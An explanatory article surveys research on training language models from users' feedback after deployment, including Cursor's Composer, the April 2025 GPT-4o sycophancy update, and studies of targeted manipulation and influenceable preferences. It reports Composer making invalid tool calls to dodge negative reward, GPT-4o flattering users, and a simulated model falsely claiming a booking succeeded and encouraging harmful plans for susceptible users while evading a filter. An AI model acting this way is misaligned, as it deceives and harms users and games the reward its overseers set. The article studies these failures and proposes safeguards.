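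In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described similar training for Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. They report that Cursor can turn users' responses into rewards, update the model, test it and release it in about five hours. In randomized comparisons, the model's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether any part of the reward comes from a learned model.

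Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Engineers fixed both problems by changing how they calculated the reward. New comparisons were enough to correct the reward model in the Atari experiments, but here the same faulty calculation would have been applied to any additional feedback.

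### Learning from what users write

Conversations contain more information than button presses, but they have to be interpreted. Jin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tried two ways of doing this. In the first, a language model rewrites an unsatisfactory answer using the user's next message, such as a request for more detail. DPO then trains the policy to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, a model summarizes each user's past conversations as a short "persona". An existing reward model uses the persona to score 64 possible answers to a request, and the best and worst become a training pair. Neither version trains a reward model on the users' feedback.

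The table shows how often OpenAI's o3 model, acting as judge, preferred each policy's answers to ChatGPT's original ones.

| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 46.3% |
| Rewrites made with it | 52.0% |
| Reward model without a persona | 47.9% |
| Reward model with a persona | 51.3% |

Most of the improvement came from training that used no information about the individual user. The user's feedback added 5.7 points to the rewriting method, and the persona added 3.4 points to the other method. In a study with ten people, participants preferred the policies trained with user information to the untrained policy in over 70% of comparisons.

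The raw feedback was also poor, and some of it was harmful or contradicted the user's earlier requests. The rewriting method gained 23.4 points on the user-based test when an existing reward model filtered the feedback, but only 2.5 points without filtering. Jin and colleagues used stored conversations and replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from a Llama model, so a user's complaint may concern a fault that the replacement answer doesn't have. They expect larger gains from a live system but haven't tested one.

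*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model on users' "Love" reactions to a chatbot's messages. Across ten past updates, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the rate of Love reactions from live users. This is strong evidence that a reward model can predict what users will react to. But the paper warns that the model mainly captures positive tone, and it recommends separate checks for factual accuracy, helpfulness and safety.

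*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains a personal assistant while someone uses it. A language model judge reads the user's next message and scores the assistant's previous response +1, −1 or 0. If the message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a hint. Training then moves the assistant toward what the same model would have written with the hint in its prompt.

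The system learned simulated users' preferences in an average of 10.3 sessions when it trained on three users together, compared with about 15 for systems that store notes about the user in memory. When it trained on one user at a time, as a personal assistant would, it took 15.0 sessions and had no real advantage over the memory-based systems. The preferences were simple, such as wanting warm phrases in comments or grading reports that were at least 100 tokens long. The system also learned one simulated student's preference for homework that didn't look AI-written.

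Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, do without rewards altogether. A deployed model reads transcripts of its own attempts, writes down general lessons, and then trains to respond without the notes as it would with them. It minimizes

$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot \mid e, x)\right)$$

where $x$ is the situation, $e$ the notes and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ the model before this round of training. Success rates rose over successive rounds in two text games whose rules the model had to discover. But a game reports truthfully that a move hit a wall, and Dong and colleagues didn't test the method on people, who can be wrong about how well an answer served them.

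| System | Where the training signal comes from | Who gave the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Suhr and Artzi | Fixed rule | Paid users, live |
| Cursor Tab | Fixed rule | Customers, live |
| Cursor Composer | Reward calculated from users' responses | Customers, live |
| *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* | Learned reward model | Users' reactions |
| Jin and colleagues, rewrites | Comparisons, filtered by an existing reward model | Users in stored conversations |
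| Jin and colleagues, personas | Existing reward model | Users in stored conversations |
| OpenClaw-RL | Judge model and hints | Simulated users |
| Online Experiential Learning | No reward | Text games |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI explained the change in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

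The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer data, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company notes that users sometimes favor more agreeable answers and thinks their ratings probably amplified the shift. OpenAI reports no test that removed only the ratings signal, so the ratings remain one suspected cause among several.

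The checks before release failed. Standard evaluations looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users seemed to like the new model in a trial, so OpenAI released it even though some expert testers said it felt slightly off. The trial wasn't an independent check, because the measures in such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which were also part of the training reward. If users overrate flattery, both the training and the trial will favor it.

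In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The model changed in a single large update rather than learning from users every hour, so the case is better evidence about users' approval as a training signal than about how often to update.

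### Training that targets susceptible users

A policy that flatters everyone is fairly easy to notice. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that training can also produce a policy that manipulates only a few people. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The model initially behaved well in almost all of their scenarios.

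Within a few rounds, the model had learned to encourage users who wanted support for drug use or violence, and to agree with extreme political views. In another scenario, an error prevented it from booking a ticket. Users gave worse ratings when it admitted this, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. Users would find out only after giving their rating.

In the therapy scenario, Williams and colleagues then had only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognize these susceptible users from details about them and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

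Training can favor targeting users who reward harmful encouragement even when they are a small minority. Suppose 98% of users give +1 for good advice and −1 for harmful encouragement, and the other 2% do the opposite. Giving everyone good advice earns an average of 0.96, and giving everyone harmful encouragement earns −0.96. A policy that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it rewards earns 1. This raises average satisfaction by only 0.04 over good advice for everyone, which would look like a modest improvement in a product trial.

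The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in standard safety data, even as much as 75% of the training data, improved scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behavior. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking scenario the policy stopped lying and instead talked users out of booking, which the filter was less likely to catch. The manipulative models often scored the same as the original on tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

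These experiments show that the training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it does so in products. Language models simulated all the users, and Williams and colleagues chose scenarios where they expected trouble. But their argument requires only that a small group of real users reward harmful answers, which is plausible.

Later studies have found related behavior but haven't followed the whole process in real users. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, found the most sycophancy when users expressed inflated views of themselves. Simple guardrails cut it by 60.9% for these prompts. The audit attributes the sycophancy to training that rewards user satisfaction, but the guardrails' success doesn't establish that cause. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) found that emotional context makes models more sycophantic, and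 argues that users who feel validated are likely to keep talking, disclose more and gradually defer to the model. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) proposes a similar cycle of sycophancy, disclosure and manipulation, but acknowledges that existing studies don't establish it.

### When the system can change what people want

Susceptible users in these simulations had bad judgment from the start. A harder problem arises if the system changes a person's preferences and the person is then sincerely satisfied. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this with a reward function that depends on the person's current state of mind, which the system's actions can change.

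Their main example is Bob, who can be his usual self or a conspiracy theorist. His usual self never wants to be shown conspiracy content, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but once he is one, he always wants to see it. Showing it to his usual self earns −100 and turns him into a conspiracy theorist, after which each showing earns 100. Three showings earn $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$. If doing nothing earns 0, a system that maximizes the sum of Bob's reactions as they occur will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

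It isn't clear that this system has made a mistake, because it maximized Bob's reward as he reported it at each moment. "Maximize the user's reward" doesn't specify which Bob should judge. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers:

| Whose judgment counts | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It can pay to change the person |
| The person at the end | Earlier objections to being changed don't count |
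| The person at the start | Their first preferences may be locked in |
| The person as they would have developed without the system | The system can't help them develop better preferences |
| The person at each moment, but the system may not alter how they develop | Often only inaction is allowed |
| The person now, looking one step ahead | Long-term harm is ignored |
| One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
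| Every version, each of which must do at least as well as if the system did nothing | Often only inaction qualifies |

Carroll and colleagues place TAMER and recommender systems in the first row, because both use people's reactions as they occur. They compare RLHF with the second row, since raters judge a response after it has affected them. A reward model trained once and then frozen resembles the third. It gives the policy no direct incentive to change the user's opinions, because later opinions don't affect the score. This is an advantage of fixed feedback over continual feedback.

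Freezing the reward can also do harm. If Bob was already a believer when the developer recorded his preferences, the system will keep him one. Retraining later may not help, because he'll ask for more of the same. Pursuing someone's first preferences can also change the person and make them miserable. Derek, for example, longs to be a poet but would hate the life. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into that life and keeps him there.

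Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't solve the problem either. A system with a short horizon has little to gain from manipulating users slowly, but it also misses delayed harms. For example, clickbait gets a click now but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system that looks further ahead will avoid it.

The examples are tiny and assume that the designer knows exactly how people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues argue that this strengthens their point, because choosing an objective is difficult even with perfect information. They also show that the same numbers can fit a case where the influence seems good. A designer can't tell a conspiracy channel from a good teacher by formula alone, and so has to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

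### The case for learning after release

A frozen system can't adapt to changes in the world. In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue that a deployed system should keep learning if no policy it can reach is optimal and it still receives a trustworthy reward. They give four reasons why its situation keeps changing: its own actions alter what happens next, the world changes independently, the people in charge revise their goals, and events occur that training never covered. They accept that a program that plays checkers perfectly doesn't need to keep learning.

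Besides Cursor Tab, their main example is the ride service Lyft, which in 2021 began using a matching system that updated itself from completed rides. Drivers completed millions more rides a year, adding over $30 million in annual revenue, and riders' pickup times improved. Lyft tested the system by alternating between the old and new policies before releasing it everywhere.

Behdin and colleagues respond to the objection that a fixed policy is safer because its developers can test it thoroughly. They argue that a fixed policy gets worse as the world changes or depends on people to step in, and that both carry risks. This is a good argument against leaving a system unchanged for years, but a weaker one against periodic retraining with a human decision before each release. They find such retraining too limiting because people control when the system learns.

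Their argument also depends heavily on the reward being trustworthy. They count click-through rates as reliable feedback, and they list a recommender that changes users' preferences as a reason to keep learning. In Carroll and colleagues' analysis, a system that learns from clicks may earn more reward by causing that change. Lyft's system had less opportunity to do so, because a completed ride is an outcome in the world, and matching a driver to a rider doesn't persuade either of them of anything. The case for continual learning is strongest when the reward is an outcome of this kind and weakest when it is the approval of someone the system is talking to.

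### Safeguards

Collecting feedback in batches gives developers time to inspect an update before users receive it, and performance seems to suffer little. Suhr and Artzi's agent improved substantially with batched updates. Its progress began to level off after the sixth of 11 rounds, but they suspect the model's own limits were the cause. In the earlier experiments, language models learned about as well when developers refreshed the models' samples only every few updates. Jackson and colleagues prefer short cycles for Composer because feedback on an outdated policy makes overoptimization more likely, but a five-hour cycle still leaves time for tests.

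Measuring the outcome after a delay can give better evidence of whether the system helped. Whether an edit remains in the code is better evidence of its value than whether the programmer accepted it. In the booking scenario, a rating given after the user had looked for the ticket would have exposed the lie. Waiting doesn't help if the system has changed what the person wants. Bob, for example, will still be satisfied a month later.

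Independent raters can catch problems in conversations that users miss or reward. These raters shouldn't be the users the policy was trained to please, and their ratings shouldn't go into the training reward. Suhr and Artzi came close to this with later judgments from recordings. They also kept the first agent available, which let them separate improvement in the agent from changes in its users. Independent raters can still miss subtle steering, as the language-model filter did in the booking scenario.

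Tests before release detect only the problems they measure. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behavior problems even when user trials looked good. It also planned trials with volunteers before some releases. These steps address the failure OpenAI had seen, but to find manipulation of a small group of users, developers would also have to look at conversations with those users, because Williams and colleagues' models did well on general tests. Reading a model's reasoning may not be enough, since the reasoning of those models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user.

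Rollback limits the damage once someone notices a problem. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. But a rollback doesn't reverse decisions that users made on the faulty version's advice, or remove the ratings they gave it. Developers should keep those ratings out of later training unless independent raters have checked them.

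### What company reports can show

Reports on deployed products provide evidence that laboratory studies can't. They show that frequent training on real users' behavior is technically possible at a very large scale, and that policies exploit weaknesses in real reward rules as well as simulated ones. The GPT-4o case also shows that a flawed update can do well in both standard evaluations and a user trial, and that a major developer may then overrule testers who doubted it.

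These accounts are much weaker evidence about how large the benefits are or how often things go wrong. Cursor's reports give percentage changes without sample sizes or margins of error, and they don't compare its methods with an equal effort spent on paid raters. The company also chose which measures to publish. It described two exploits that its engineers caught, but outsiders can't tell how many they missed. Outside pressure can improve what companies disclose. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) criticized OpenAI's first statement on GPT-4o as thin and welcomed the second as similar to a good report on a service outage.

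Public failures are also a biased sample, because users are more likely to notice a chatbot that flatters everyone than one that misleads two people in a hundred. A company could provide better evidence by randomly assigning some users to a policy trained without user feedback, following both groups for several months, and letting outside raters examine the conversations. It would have to commit, before seeing the results, to publishing them.
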